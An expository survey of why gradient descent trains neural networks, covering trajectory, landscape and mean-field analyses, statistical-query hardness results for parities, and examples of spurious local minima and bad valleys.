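# Trajectory, landscape and mean-field theories of neural network training, and where each stops short of a convergence rate

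## What would a theory of neural network training have to prove?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training the network means choosing weights that make its outputs match known examples. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how the error changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest, and repeats. For a general function of many variables, this procedure is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point. On large neural networks it usually reaches the lowest error or comes close, and a substantial mathematical literature, most of it from the past decade, tries to explain why. The papers make different assumptions and often use the word "convergence" for different results.

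### The network and its loss

The simplest network in this literature has two layers. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = s(m) Σ a_i σ(w_i·x), with i running from 1 to m.

Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron. Neuron i has a weight vector w_i with d entries. It computes the inner product of w_i with the input, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by an output weight a_i. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). The number m of hidden neurons is the width, and s(m) is a scaling factor that depends only on the width.

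A network with L layers starts from z_0 = x and computes z_l = σ(W_l z_{l−1}) for each hidden layer l = 1, …, L−1, where W_l is a matrix of weights and σ acts on each entry separately. The output is W_L z_{L−1}. The two-layer formula is the case L = 2, with the vectors w_i as the rows of W_1. The letter θ stands for all the weights together.

The functions σ(w_i·x) are the network's features. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Fang, Dong and Zhang, 2020) compares ordinary training with a simpler procedure that draws the w_i at random, freezes them and trains only the output weights. The network is then linear in its trainable weights, and classical theory covers its training for the usual losses. The analysis becomes difficult when training also changes the w_i. Feature learning means that the features change substantially as a result.

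Given n training samples (x_j, y_j), the training loss is the average error on them,

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_j), y_j),

where ℓ is often the squared error ½(f(x_j) − y_j)². The population loss is the expected error on fresh data from the same source. The two can part company completely. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some of which Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) replicated in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, large networks reached zero training error on data with random labels, where there is nothing to learn about fresh data. A proof that the training loss goes to zero is therefore a statement about fitting and needs a separate argument before it becomes one about prediction. Some theorists work with the population loss directly. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer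 Neural Networks*, assume that training never uses an example twice, so that every step follows, on average, the slope of the population loss.

### Steps and flow

Gradient descent updates the weights by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇F(θ(t)),

where ∇F is the gradient, the list of slopes in all weights, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces ∇F with the gradient on one sample or a small batch. Gradient flow is the idealisation with infinitesimally small steps, the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇F(θ). Theorists like it because the loss then obeys a simple balance, dF/dt = −‖∇F(θ)‖²: it falls for as long as the gradient is not zero.

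This balance shows that a proof of fast training needs a lower bound on the gradient relative to the loss. If ‖∇F‖² is at least cF all along the path, for some fixed c > 0, then the loss at time t is at most e^(−ct) times the initial loss. Such a bound is hard to prove for a network whose weights are moving. A result for gradient flow must also be converted into a number of steps. Covering a time t takes t/η steps, and the step size η must be small enough for the discrete path to stay near the continuous one.

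### Why convex theory does not apply

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. Every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum, a point with the lowest attainable loss, so gradient descent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

Even a network with one input, one neuron and no nonlinearity can have a nonconvex loss. Let f(x) = awx, with the single training example x = 1, y = 1. The loss ½(aw − 1)² is zero at (a, w) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is ½ at their midpoint (0, 0), where convexity would require it to be at most zero.

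The gradient is zero at (0, 0), but the point is a saddle, not a minimum, because the loss falls if a and w grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. It is a strict saddle, meaning that the surface has strictly negative curvature in at least one direction, so a small disturbance is enough to start the weights downhill. With one more layer, f(x) = abwx, the origin is still a saddle, but all second derivatives are zero there, so there is no negative curvature that an algorithm could use to escape.

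Besides saddles and maxima, a nonconvex surface can have spurious local minima, which are lower than everything nearby but higher than the global minimum. If gradient descent reaches one, it stays there. A landscape without spurious local minima is called benign.

Classical theory gives a weaker guarantee for nonconvex functions. Suppose the gradient changes by at most B times the distance moved, for one constant B that holds everywhere. If the loss is bounded below and the step size is less than 2/B, the gradient tends to zero. But Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, points out that no such global constant exists for a neural network. The toy example lacks one because the second derivative of its loss in a is w², which is unbounded. ReLU networks have the further problem that the derivative of the activation jumps at zero. Even where the theorem holds, it does not rule out the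 weights ending at a saddle or a spurious minimum, or diverging to infinity while the gradient shrinks.

### Five questions for a theorem

Sun divides the optimisation problem into convergence, speed, and the quality of the point reached. A guarantee for a finite network also has a price in neurons and a set of preconditions. That makes five things to ask of any result:

- From which starting weights does it hold: random ones, ones already close to a solution, or a special construction?
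- What does it assume about the data and the form of the network?
- How many steps T does training need to bring the loss down to a target ε?
- How many neurons m does it need, as a function of n, d and ε?
- Is the end point a global minimum or only a stationary point?

A convergence rate is a bound on the loss after T steps. In optimisation, a "linear" rate means that each step multiplies the loss by a constant below one, so the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the loss starts at 1 and each step removes 1 per cent of it, reaching one millionth takes 1,375 steps. At a polynomial rate such as 1/T, it takes a million. If the number of steps grows like 2^d, it is exponential in the input dimension d, and at d = 100 it is about 10^30, which no computer will finish. The same terms apply to network width.

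In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) answer all five questions with a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks. The hidden weights start as independent Gaussian vectors, and the output weights are random signs that stay fixed. The n inputs have unit length, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the training loss falls at a linear rate to zero, a global minimum, provided the width is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the inputs. It is positive but approaches zero as two inputs become parallel.

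The guarantee is complete, but it requires an extremely wide network. For n = 1,000 samples, the factor n⁶ in the width alone is 10^18 neurons. The guaranteed linear rate also slows as n grows. In the version that Arora and colleagues restate, the step size η is at most of order λ₀/n², and the theorem guarantees that each step removes a fraction ηλ₀/2 of the loss. The bound on T therefore grows like (n²/λ₀²) log(1/ε).

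More recent work requires fewer neurons but gives a weaker guarantee. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, study networks of any fixed depth with smooth activations, and add random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow. The initial weights are Gaussian, and the required width grows roughly as n², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the data and the scaling. The expected training loss falls exponentially in time to a positive floor, which is lower if the noise is weaker and the network correspondingly wider. For shallow networks, they also prove convergence to zero loss if the noise eventually stops. The main theorem uses continuous time, so it does not establish how many discrete steps are needed.

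No known theorem meets every requirement for such a theory. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) review the finite-width results and conclude that a general theory for nonlinear networks "remains elusive" if it must hold for arbitrary starting weights without a special scaling, a favourable starting region or structural assumptions.

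### Two scalings and a teacher

Du and colleagues set the factor s(m) to 1/√m, while Mei and colleagues set it to 1/m. At a random start the neurons' contributions have mixed signs and largely cancel, so a sum of m independent terms of order one typically has size √m. With 10,000 neurons the sum is around 100, so the output is around 1 under 1/√m and around 0.01 under 1/m. As the width goes to infinity, the two scalings lead to different limits, and a theorem about one limit does not carry over to the other.

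Many theorems also replace real data with an artificial task. In the teacher-student setting, a fixed "teacher" network produces the labels, and a "student" network trains to match it. If the student has the same form as the teacher and at least as many neurons, the researcher knows in advance that weights with zero loss exist and what they look like. The researcher can then measure progress using the overlaps, which are the inner products among the student's and teacher's weight vectors.

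Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduce a small experiment of this kind in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The inputs are two-dimensional, the teacher has three ReLU neurons and the student has 200. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weight vectors grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions, so the student had learned the teacher's features. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved, a regime that theorists call lazy training. Proofs in this setting often assume Gaussian inputs as well as labels from a teacher, a combination that Du and colleagues call unrealistic.

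### The path, the surface and the distribution

Mei and colleagues open their paper by asking whether SGD reaches a global optimum and, if so, whether that is "because local minima are absent, or because SGD somehow avoids them", two possibilities that require different mathematics.

In trajectory analysis, researchers follow the path that gradient descent takes from a particular starting point. They may track the weights, a few overlaps, or, as Du and colleagues do, the network's predictions on the n training samples. The argument doesn't depend on the loss surface in regions the path never enters. When it succeeds, it bounds the loss at every step.

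Landscape analysis concerns the loss surface, whatever algorithm runs on it. The aim is to prove that the landscape is benign and that all its saddles are strict. If the loss is also smooth, general theorems guarantee that gradient descent with a little added noise finds a global minimum in polynomial time.

Mean-field analysis replaces the individual neurons with the distribution of their weights. With the factor 1/m, the output is an average over the m neurons, so it depends only on how their weights are distributed. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, training changes a continuous distribution according to a partial differential equation.

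This threefold division comes from the research literature. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (He, 2022) sorts earlier work into trajectory, landscape and mean-field analysis. It finds that trajectory analysis requires widths too large for practice or assumptions that are too strong, landscape analysis offers no easy way to derive a convergence rate, and mean-field analysis needs infinitely or exponentially many neurons. Arora and colleagues grouped the literature in the same way three years earlier.

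The boundaries between trajectory, landscape and mean-field theories are less settled, mainly because sources classify work on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) differently. The NTK is the matrix of inner products between the network's parameter gradients at pairs of inputs. He counts work based on it as trajectory analysis. *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer ResNets with Homogeneous Activation Functions* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives it a separate category alongside landscape and mean-field analysis. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) groups it with mean-field theory under infinite-width limits and puts the dynamics of noisy training under a separate heading. The NTK convergence proofs for finite networks follow the path of training, so they fit most naturally under trajectory analysis.

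Around 2018, researchers shifted their focus from landscapes to trajectories. One reason was that networks kept failing to have the hoped-for geometry, with no spurious minima and only strict saddles. Arora and colleagues note that even simple nonlinear shallow networks and three-layer linear networks lack this combination. The other reason was that a landscape proof has to hold over the whole surface, although training visits only a small part of it. Such a proof also leaves out the starting weights, which in practice strongly affect whether a deep network trains at all.

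## Could any guarantee hold for every finite network?

No theorem can guarantee that every finite network, whatever the data and starting weights, reaches low population loss in a polynomial number of steps. Small networks can represent functions that gradient descent provably fails to find, at least when it uses gradients of limited precision averaged over many examples. Guaranteeing only a small gradient requires far fewer conditions, and a theorem that does so with an explicit rate appeared in August 2026. Any guarantee beyond a small gradient requires an assumption about the target, the data or the width.

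### Parities and statistical queries

The standard example of a hard target is a parity function. The input is a list of d bits, and the label is +1 if the bits in a secret subset of positions include an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. There are 2^d possible subsets. Even a guess that includes all but one of the secret positions agrees with the label on exactly half of all inputs, no better than a coin toss.

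A learner that sees individual examples can find the subset quickly. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the method given in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), typically solves the system with little more than d examples.

The parities become hard to learn when the learner sees only averages. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) introduced a model of this kind of learning in a search for algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, together with a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the expected value of q. For instance, q can measure how often the first bit is 1 while the label is −1. An efficient algorithm may make only polynomially many queries, and 1/τ must also be polynomial, so that averaging over a reasonable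 number of examples would answer each query. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm of this kind learns the parities.

The main argument counts how many parities each query can rule out. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the learner asks for the correlation E[g(x)y], where g has mean square at most 1. Any two different parities have zero correlation, so the squares of g's correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation of size τ or more with g. If the secret parity is any of the others, zero is an acceptable answer, and that answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. Finding the target therefore takes roughly 2^d τ² queries, the figure given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). At d = 100, with a tolerance τ of one in a million, that is about 10^18 queries. The full theorem extends this argument to queries that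 are not simple correlations.

### Why the theorem applies to gradient descent

For the squared loss, the gradient of the population loss is

∇F = E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[y∇f(x)],

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Only the second term involves the target, and each of its entries is a correlation between the label and a function that the learner can compute. Training a network with p weights for T steps thus takes at most pT queries.

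Full-batch gradient descent averages over all n training samples at every step, which estimates the population gradient with an error of order 1/√n. If rounding errors are clearly larger than this sampling error, the samples provide no more information than statistical queries would. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard model of gradient descent to apply Kearns's theorem to neural networks, which can represent every parity at a size proportional to d. The paper concludes that an explanation of successful training cannot be adequate if it works for arbitrary targets. It also proves that hard targets coexist with a largely benign landscape in a related model, the tree tensor network, so bad local minima need not be the cause of the difficulty.

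In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) fixed the weights, drew the secret parity at random, and bounded how much the gradient varies with the draw. Its variance is at most G²/2^d, where G² bounds the mean squared length of ∇f. At d = 100 the typical variation is below 10^−15 times G, so the gradient is practically the same whichever parity produced the labels. The bound holds for every architecture, so extra width or depth cannot help unless it makes G exponentially large.

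Their experiment used ReLU networks with 10d hidden neurons, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the subset isn't known in advance. A suitable architecture can solve it for one fixed parity, such as the parity of all d bits.

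### Precision and batch size

Nearly identical population gradients do not by themselves prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of individual inputs.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the power of SGD depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradient, whose entries are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(pT), up to a term for the allowed failure probability, SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learning algorithm that works from samples, with polynomial overhead in the number of steps. For ρ = 0.001, the imitation works with batches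 of fewer than 125 examples, and the statistical-query limit applies above roughly a million examples times a logarithmic factor. The power of SGD between these two batch sizes is not settled. Full-batch gradient descent follows the same pattern, with imitation possible if ρ is below 1/(8n).

The imitation works because, at this precision, each example measurably changes the average. Abbe and colleagues design a network whose gradients give the number of examples in a batch that begin with a given string of bits. They lengthen the string over successive batches until only one example matches, then read off the rest of that example. After collecting enough examples, the network can run any algorithm on them, including Gaussian elimination. This requires an architecture and starting weights designed for the purpose, so it gives no reason to expect that an ordinary network with random weights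 will learn parities.

### Hard targets with Gaussian inputs

Parities on bits are very different from the teacher-student tasks in most convergence theorems. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound for a task much closer to those. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, the labels contain no noise, and the teacher is a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU or sigmoid neurons. Learning such teachers from correlational queries takes at least d^(c log m) queries for some constant c > 0, even at a tolerance as fine as d^(−c log m). This bound is polynomial in d for fixed m, but it grows faster than any polynomial if m increases with d.

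The proof builds a parity into the teacher. For a chosen set of k = log₂ m of the d input coordinates, the teacher has one neuron for each of the 2^k = m patterns of plus and minus signs on them. A neuron's output weight is +1 if its pattern has an even number of minus signs and −1 if the number is odd. Teachers built on different sets of coordinates are exactly uncorrelated, so a counting argument like the one for parities applies. With d = 100 and m = 1,024, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 such teachers to tell apart.

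The lower bound holds for any student of polynomial size. Goel and colleagues note that this includes heavily overparameterised students and training in the NTK regime. The bound also explains why positive results for Gaussian inputs typically assume that the teacher's weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, that its output weights are positive, or both. These assumptions exclude the hard teachers, which have many overlapping weight vectors and output weights of both signs.

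### What the hardness results assume

The bounds of Kearns and of Goel and colleagues rely on no unproved conjecture, but they cover only algorithms that learn from approximate averages. They do not cover SGD on single examples. Proving without such a conjecture that SGD on single examples must fail would also prove that P differs from NP. This is because if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find small networks that fit the data and predict well, and SGD on a suitable network could imitate that algorithm.

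Results that cover all efficient algorithms depend on conjectures. If one-way functions exist, which is the basic assumption of cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a polynomial-size network can compute.

Minimising the training loss is hard too. Abbe and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest (1992), who showed that it is NP-hard for a network with only two hidden neurons, even when a network of the same form produced the labels, so zero loss is attainable. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time training method succeeds on every such data set.

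### Fitting the samples and learning the function

These results seem to clash with the theorem of Du and colleagues, in which a sufficiently wide network reaches zero training loss for any bounded labels, including those from a parity. With d = 100 and n = 1,000 random inputs scaled to unit length, no two inputs are parallel, so gradient descent on a wide enough network will fit all 1,000 parity labels.

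The theorem does not constrain the network's output on any of the other inputs, of which there are about 10^30. Abbe and colleagues observe that a large network typically has many solutions with zero training error and that "most of them would generalize horribly". Kearns's theorem and the bound of Goel and colleagues concern the population loss, so they do not limit how well a network can fit the samples.

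The NP-hardness of training does not conflict with these guarantees either, because it concerns networks too small to fit arbitrary labels, and extra width removes that obstacle. A theorem guaranteeing low training loss can allow arbitrary labels if it assumes enough neurons, but for small networks it has to restrict the data. A theorem about population loss has to restrict the target at any width.

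### A rate for any width, depth, data and initialisation

*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) bounds the time to reach a small gradient, a weaker goal than low loss, without conditions on the width, depth, data set or starting weights. The activation must have a bounded derivative that does not itself change too abruptly, so tanh, sigmoid and smoothed versions of ReLU qualify, but ReLU does not. The loss must be a smooth function of the network's output, as the squared error and the usual classification losses are.

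In place of the global constant B that neural networks lack, Mu and Klabjan use a polynomial in the size of the weights. For any two weight settings θ and θ′, the gradient changes by at most

C (1 + √F(θ)) P(‖θ‖, ‖θ′‖) ‖θ′ − θ‖,

where C is a constant and P is a polynomial of degree 2L − 2. The toy networks from the previous section show where the degree comes from. For f(x) = awx, with L = 2, the second derivative of the loss in a is w² at x = 1, which has degree 2. For f(x) = abwx, with L = 3, it is b²w², of degree 4. Each further layer multiplies in another weight, which the second derivative squares.

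The larger the weights, the more abruptly the gradient can change, so the step size has to shrink as they grow. Mu and Klabjan set it at step t to

η_t = 1 / [K (1 + √F(θ(t))) (1 + ‖θ(t)‖ + … + ‖θ(t)‖^(2L−2))],

with another constant K. The formula uses only the current loss and the current weights. With this choice, every step lowers the loss by at least η_t‖∇F(θ(t))‖²/(2L). The loss cannot fall below zero, so all these reductions together cannot exceed the initial loss. It follows that the smallest squared gradient norm in the first T steps is at most 2L F(θ(0)) divided by the sum of the step sizes.

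The weights could still grow so quickly that the step sizes add up to very little. Mu and Klabjan prove by induction that ‖θ(T)‖^(2L−2) grows no faster than T^((L−1)/L). The sum of the step sizes then grows at least as fast as T^(1/L), and the smallest squared gradient norm falls at the rate O(1/T^(1/L)). If the weights stay within a fixed distance of the origin, a constant step size gives the faster rate O(1/T) at every depth.

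The general rate is extremely slow for deep networks. With L layers, cutting the bound by a factor of 10,000 takes 10,000^L times as many steps, which is 10^8 times as many for two layers and 10^40 for ten. If the weights stay bounded, 10,000 times as many steps are enough. The hidden constants also grow polynomially with the width and exponentially with the depth.

The guarantee concerns only the smallest gradient encountered during training, and the loss can still be high where the gradient is small. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the theorem without learning anything. If the toy network f(x) = awx starts at a = w = 0, the gradient is already zero, so the theorem holds from the first step, but the loss stays at ½ forever. Parities give a less contrived example. If the training set consists of all 2^d inputs and the network outputs zero on every one, the squared loss is ½, but for a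 typical parity the gradient's norm is at most about G/2^(d/2).

The loss may not even have a stationary point. For example, log(1 + e^(−w)) keeps falling as w increases, and its slope approaches zero but never reaches it. The theorem allows a network's weights to diverge to infinity in the same way.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Mu and Klabjan tested the step-size rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks had hidden layers of 512 neurons and the smooth activation GELU. Steps that shrank with the weight norm and the loss, as in the formula, trained the networks faster and more stably than constant steps between 0.05 and 0.1.

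Unlike the theorem, these runs used minibatches of 512 images and replaced the constant K with a tuned value. For a four-layer network with CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, the theorem's K is more than six billion, which would force the step size below 2 × 10^−10. The experiment therefore supports shrinking the steps as the weights grow, but provides little evidence about the rate itself.

In a second experiment, Mu and Klabjan tested the effect of depth. Adding layers normally adds weights as well, so they built networks whose layers share one set of weights and varied only the number of layers. Deeper networks generally trained more slowly, and the eight-layer one was the slowest. The exception was the two-layer network, whose loss fell quickly but then levelled off above all the others. When they trained it for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, its weights kept growing while the loss barely changed,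 as one would expect if training was approaching a stationary point at infinity.

Mu and Klabjan take the slowdown as a sign that the dependence on depth is real, at least for the broader class of models that their proof covers. But slower curves do not establish the exponent 1/L. Mu and Klabjan have no matching lower bound and leave open whether the rate can be improved.

### Stationary points outside an exceptional set

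Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, published two months earlier, requires more conditions but proves a result about the loss. The theorem covers networks built from many standard components, including a common form of the transformer. The components must be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point, which again excludes ReLU. One layer must also be wide enough. In Wang's main examples, which have d inputs and d outputs, that layer needs more than nd neurons. For n = 1,000 and d = 100, this means more than 100,000 neurons, compared with the factor of 10^18 in the theorem of Du and colleagues.

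Wang also assumes a local condition on the gradient's direction relative to some stationary point. Every continuously differentiable function satisfies this condition with some constant, but a bad constant enlarges the region the proof must control and reduces the permitted step size. Under these assumptions, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size reaches a region where the gradient is below a chosen threshold from almost every starting point.

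The argument uses the NTK matrix at the current weights, not only at initialisation. Let μ be its smallest eigenvalue. For the squared loss, the gradient satisfies

‖∇F‖² ≥ (2μ/n) F,

which is the kind of lower bound on the gradient that a proof of fast training needs. Wang proves that μ is positive at every step before the gradient reaches the threshold. It can shrink towards zero during training, however, so the theorem does not give a number of steps known in advance.

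The inequality also constrains the landscape, because wherever μ is positive, the gradient can vanish only if the loss is zero. Wang shows that μ is positive outside an exceptional set of weights with zero volume, so every stationary point outside that set fits all the samples exactly. This does not guarantee that gradient descent converges to a global minimum, because the path can approach the exceptional set without entering it.

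The toy network f(x) = awx shows how this can happen. With the single example x = 1, y = 1, μ equals a² + w², so the exceptional set is the point (0, 0). Every other stationary point has zero loss. Yet if training starts at (0.5, −0.5), gradient flow keeps a = −w and converges to the saddle at (0, 0). Only starting points on this line are affected, but Wang's theorem does not establish that such points are equally rare in a large network.

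## Do neural network loss surfaces have bad local minima?

Some neural network loss surfaces have bad local minima, meaning ones whose loss is above the global minimum, even when the network is larger than its task requires. Linear networks have none under mild conditions. Nonlinear networks can have them at any width, and in small teacher-student tasks gradient descent often ends in one. Sufficiently wide networks with suitable activations have the weaker property that every point has a path to the lowest loss along which the loss never exceeds its starting value. None of these results bounds the number of steps gradient descent takes to converge.

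### The spin-glass argument

In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues applied the mathematics of spin glasses to neural networks. A spin glass is a model of a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. The link comes from writing a ReLU network's output as a sum over all paths from the inputs to the output. A path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it if all its neurons are active, and nothing otherwise. Choromanska and colleagues assumed that a path is active at random, regardless of the input. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, call the step that removes the ReLUs somewhat unrealistic, since it essentially leaves a linear network. Under a few further assumptions, the loss becomes a polynomial in the weights,

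Σ X_{i_1…i_L} w_{i_1} ⋯ w_{i_L},

with Gaussian random coefficients X.

For such a polynomial, one can calculate the expected number of stationary points as the width goes to infinity. Choromanska and colleagues sorted these points by index, the number of independent directions in which the surface curves downwards. A typical local minimum has index zero. They found a layered structure, in which stationary points with low index lie closer to the global minimum than those with high index.

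This picture supported the conjecture that most local minima of large networks are nearly as good as the global minimum. If so, a training run that stalls at a high loss is probably near a saddle point, as Dauphin and colleagues had already argued. A bolder hypothesis was that every local minimum is global. The calculation proved neither claim for an actual network, because its coefficients are random rather than derived from a data set.

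### Linear networks

The bolder hypothesis is true for linear networks, in which σ(z) = z. Baldi and Hornik proved it for two layers in 1989, and Kawaguchi extended the result to any depth in 2016. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the labels, which may have several entries each. If X and Y have full row rank, every local minimum of

‖Y − W_L ⋯ W_1 X‖²

is a global minimum.

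Sun and colleagues outline a later, simpler proof, which can be illustrated with the toy network f(x) = abwx and the single example x = 1, y = 1. Let r = abw. The loss ½(r − 1)² is convex in r, so if r is not 1, moving it slightly towards 1 lowers the loss. Small changes in the weights are always enough to make such a move. Even at a = b = w = 0, raising all three weights to 0.1 gives r = 0.001. So no point with r ≠ 1 is a local minimum.

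In the general case, the product W_L ⋯ W_1 can equal any matrix R of the right shape whose rank is at most the smallest layer width, counting the input and output as layers. The proof first shows that every local minimum in the weights has the same loss as some local minimum of ‖Y − RX‖² over these matrices. It then shows that this simpler problem has no spurious minima. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the rank limit has no effect, and the simpler problem is ordinary linear regression. In that case, under slightly stronger conditions on the data, a stationary point is a global minimum if the product has full rank and a saddle otherwise.

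The theorem does not bound how long gradient descent takes to get past the saddles. It also does little to explain why practical networks train well. A linear network computes only linear functions of its input, whatever its depth. The theorem also holds at any width, so it does not explain why practitioners find wide nonlinear networks much easier to train than narrow ones.

### Flat minima and bad valleys

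With a nonlinear activation, a single neuron is enough for a spurious minimum. Take the output aσ(wx) with σ(z) = (z − 1)², a variant of an example in Sun and colleagues, and again the one sample x = 1, y = 1. The loss is

½(a(w − 1)² − 1)².

At a = −1, w = 1 the output is zero and the loss is ½. At all nearby weights a is negative, so the output is zero or below and the loss is at least ½. This makes the point a local minimum, although a = 1, w = 2 gives zero loss. For one neuron and one sample, such minima exist exactly when the activation equals zero at one of its local minima or maxima. ReLU has this property because it is zero for all negative inputs. If w is negative, the neuron is inactive on the sample, so small changes to the weights don't affect the output.

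The spurious minimum in the example is flat and can be escaped. With w fixed at 1, raising a from −1 to 1 leaves the loss at ½. Raising w from 1 to 2 then lowers it to zero.

Flat minima like this one differ from real traps, which are called bad valleys or spurious valleys. The weights whose loss is at most a given level c may form several disconnected regions, and a region that contains no global minimum is a bad valley. A surface without bad valleys can still have flat local minima above the global minimum, but not strict ones.

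A theorem that excludes bad valleys shows that a path out of a flat minimum exists, but gradient descent can still get stuck there. In the example, gradient flow from a = −1, w = 1.1 moves w back to 1 and stops at about a = −0.9975, with the loss still at ½.

### How wide a network must be to have no bad valleys

A width of n, the number of training samples, is usually enough to rule out bad valleys. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and its outputs on the n samples form a matrix of rank n. The output weights alone can then produce any predictions on the samples. With the hidden weights fixed, a loss such as the squared error is convex in the output weights, so the loss falls along a straight line from the current output weights to ones that fit the samples perfectly. Nguyen and Hein gave conditions of this kind under which a local minimum must be global. A no-bad-valley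 proof is harder at points where the rank is lower, for example because two neurons are identical, since it requires a path to a full-rank point along which the loss never increases.

Sun and colleagues state a theorem of this type for networks of any depth. It requires distinct samples, at least n neurons in the last hidden layer, and a strictly monotonic activation that takes every real value and meets one further technical condition. These requirements exclude ReLU and the sigmoid. A companion theorem allows any continuous activation but rules out only bad basins, which are bounded regions without a global minimum where the loss is lower than everywhere just outside. With only n − 1 neurons in the last hidden layer, some data sets and activations give a strict spurious minimum.

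For two-layer networks, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna replaced the number of samples n with an intrinsic dimension, the number of linearly independent functions that σ(w·x) can produce as w varies. On n samples, this dimension is at most n. For σ(z) = z² and d inputs, it is at most d(d+1)/2 regardless of the number of samples, so 5,050 neurons suffice when d = 100.

These widths are much smaller than the n⁶ neurons in the theorem of Du and colleagues. For n = 1,000 samples, 1,000 neurons in one layer are enough to rule out bad valleys. But their theorem also gives a linear convergence rate, which does not follow from the absence of bad valleys.

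Extra width does not always remove the flat minima. For any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are labels for which a two-layer sigmoid network has a spurious minimum, however wide it is. This contradicts a theorem, long accepted by researchers, that such a network has no spurious minima if it has at least n hidden neurons. The proof showed only that from any point, after an arbitrarily small nudge, some path of strictly falling loss leads to a global minimum. The one-neuron example also has this property, despite its spurious minimum. From a = −1, w = 1.1, raising a to 100 lowers the loss all the way to zero.

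### Paths to infinity

Even if every local minimum is global, the loss can fall forever along a path on which the weights diverge. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) gives an example with the linear network f(x) = abwx, where a = −1/k, b = √k, w = 1/k and k grows. The output at x = 1 is −k^(−3/2), which rises towards zero. The loss ½(abw − 1)² therefore falls towards ½ rather than its global minimum of 0, while b goes to infinity. At k = 100, b is 10 and the loss is about 0.501.

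Gradient descent need not follow such a path, and Liang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether it does in practice. But neither a theorem about local minima nor the classical guarantee that the gradient tends to zero can rule out that it does.

In 2018, Liang, Sun, Jason Lee and Srikant proved that adding one exponential neuron and a penalty on its output weight makes every local minimum global in a broad class of classification problems. Later examples showed that the added neuron can create a path from a former local minimum to infinity.

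The 2019 paper by Liang and colleagues avoids both problems for a two-layer network with at least n + 1 neurons, whose activation is the square of ReLU. A penalty on the cubes of the weight sizes makes the loss go to infinity whenever the weights do. For almost every choice of sufficiently small penalty coefficients, the network classifies all n training samples correctly at every local minimum. They compare this result with proofs of linear convergence from the same period, which could require on the order of n²⁴ neurons in every layer. Unlike the landscape theorem, those proofs bound the training time.

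### Strict minima in a simple task

The counterexamples so far use special labels or flat regions, and one might hope that natural tasks avoid them. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved otherwise for one of the simplest teacher-student tasks. The teacher has M neurons and the student has K, and both networks add up their ReLU neurons with all output weights equal to one. The inputs are Gaussian, the teacher's weight vectors v_1, …, v_M are orthogonal and of unit length, and training minimises the population loss

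½ E[(Σ σ(w_i·x) − Σ σ(v_j·x))²].

For K = M, spurious local minima exist at every size from 6 to 20. They also exist in any higher input dimension and, if the dimension is high enough, for almost all randomly drawn teachers of these sizes.

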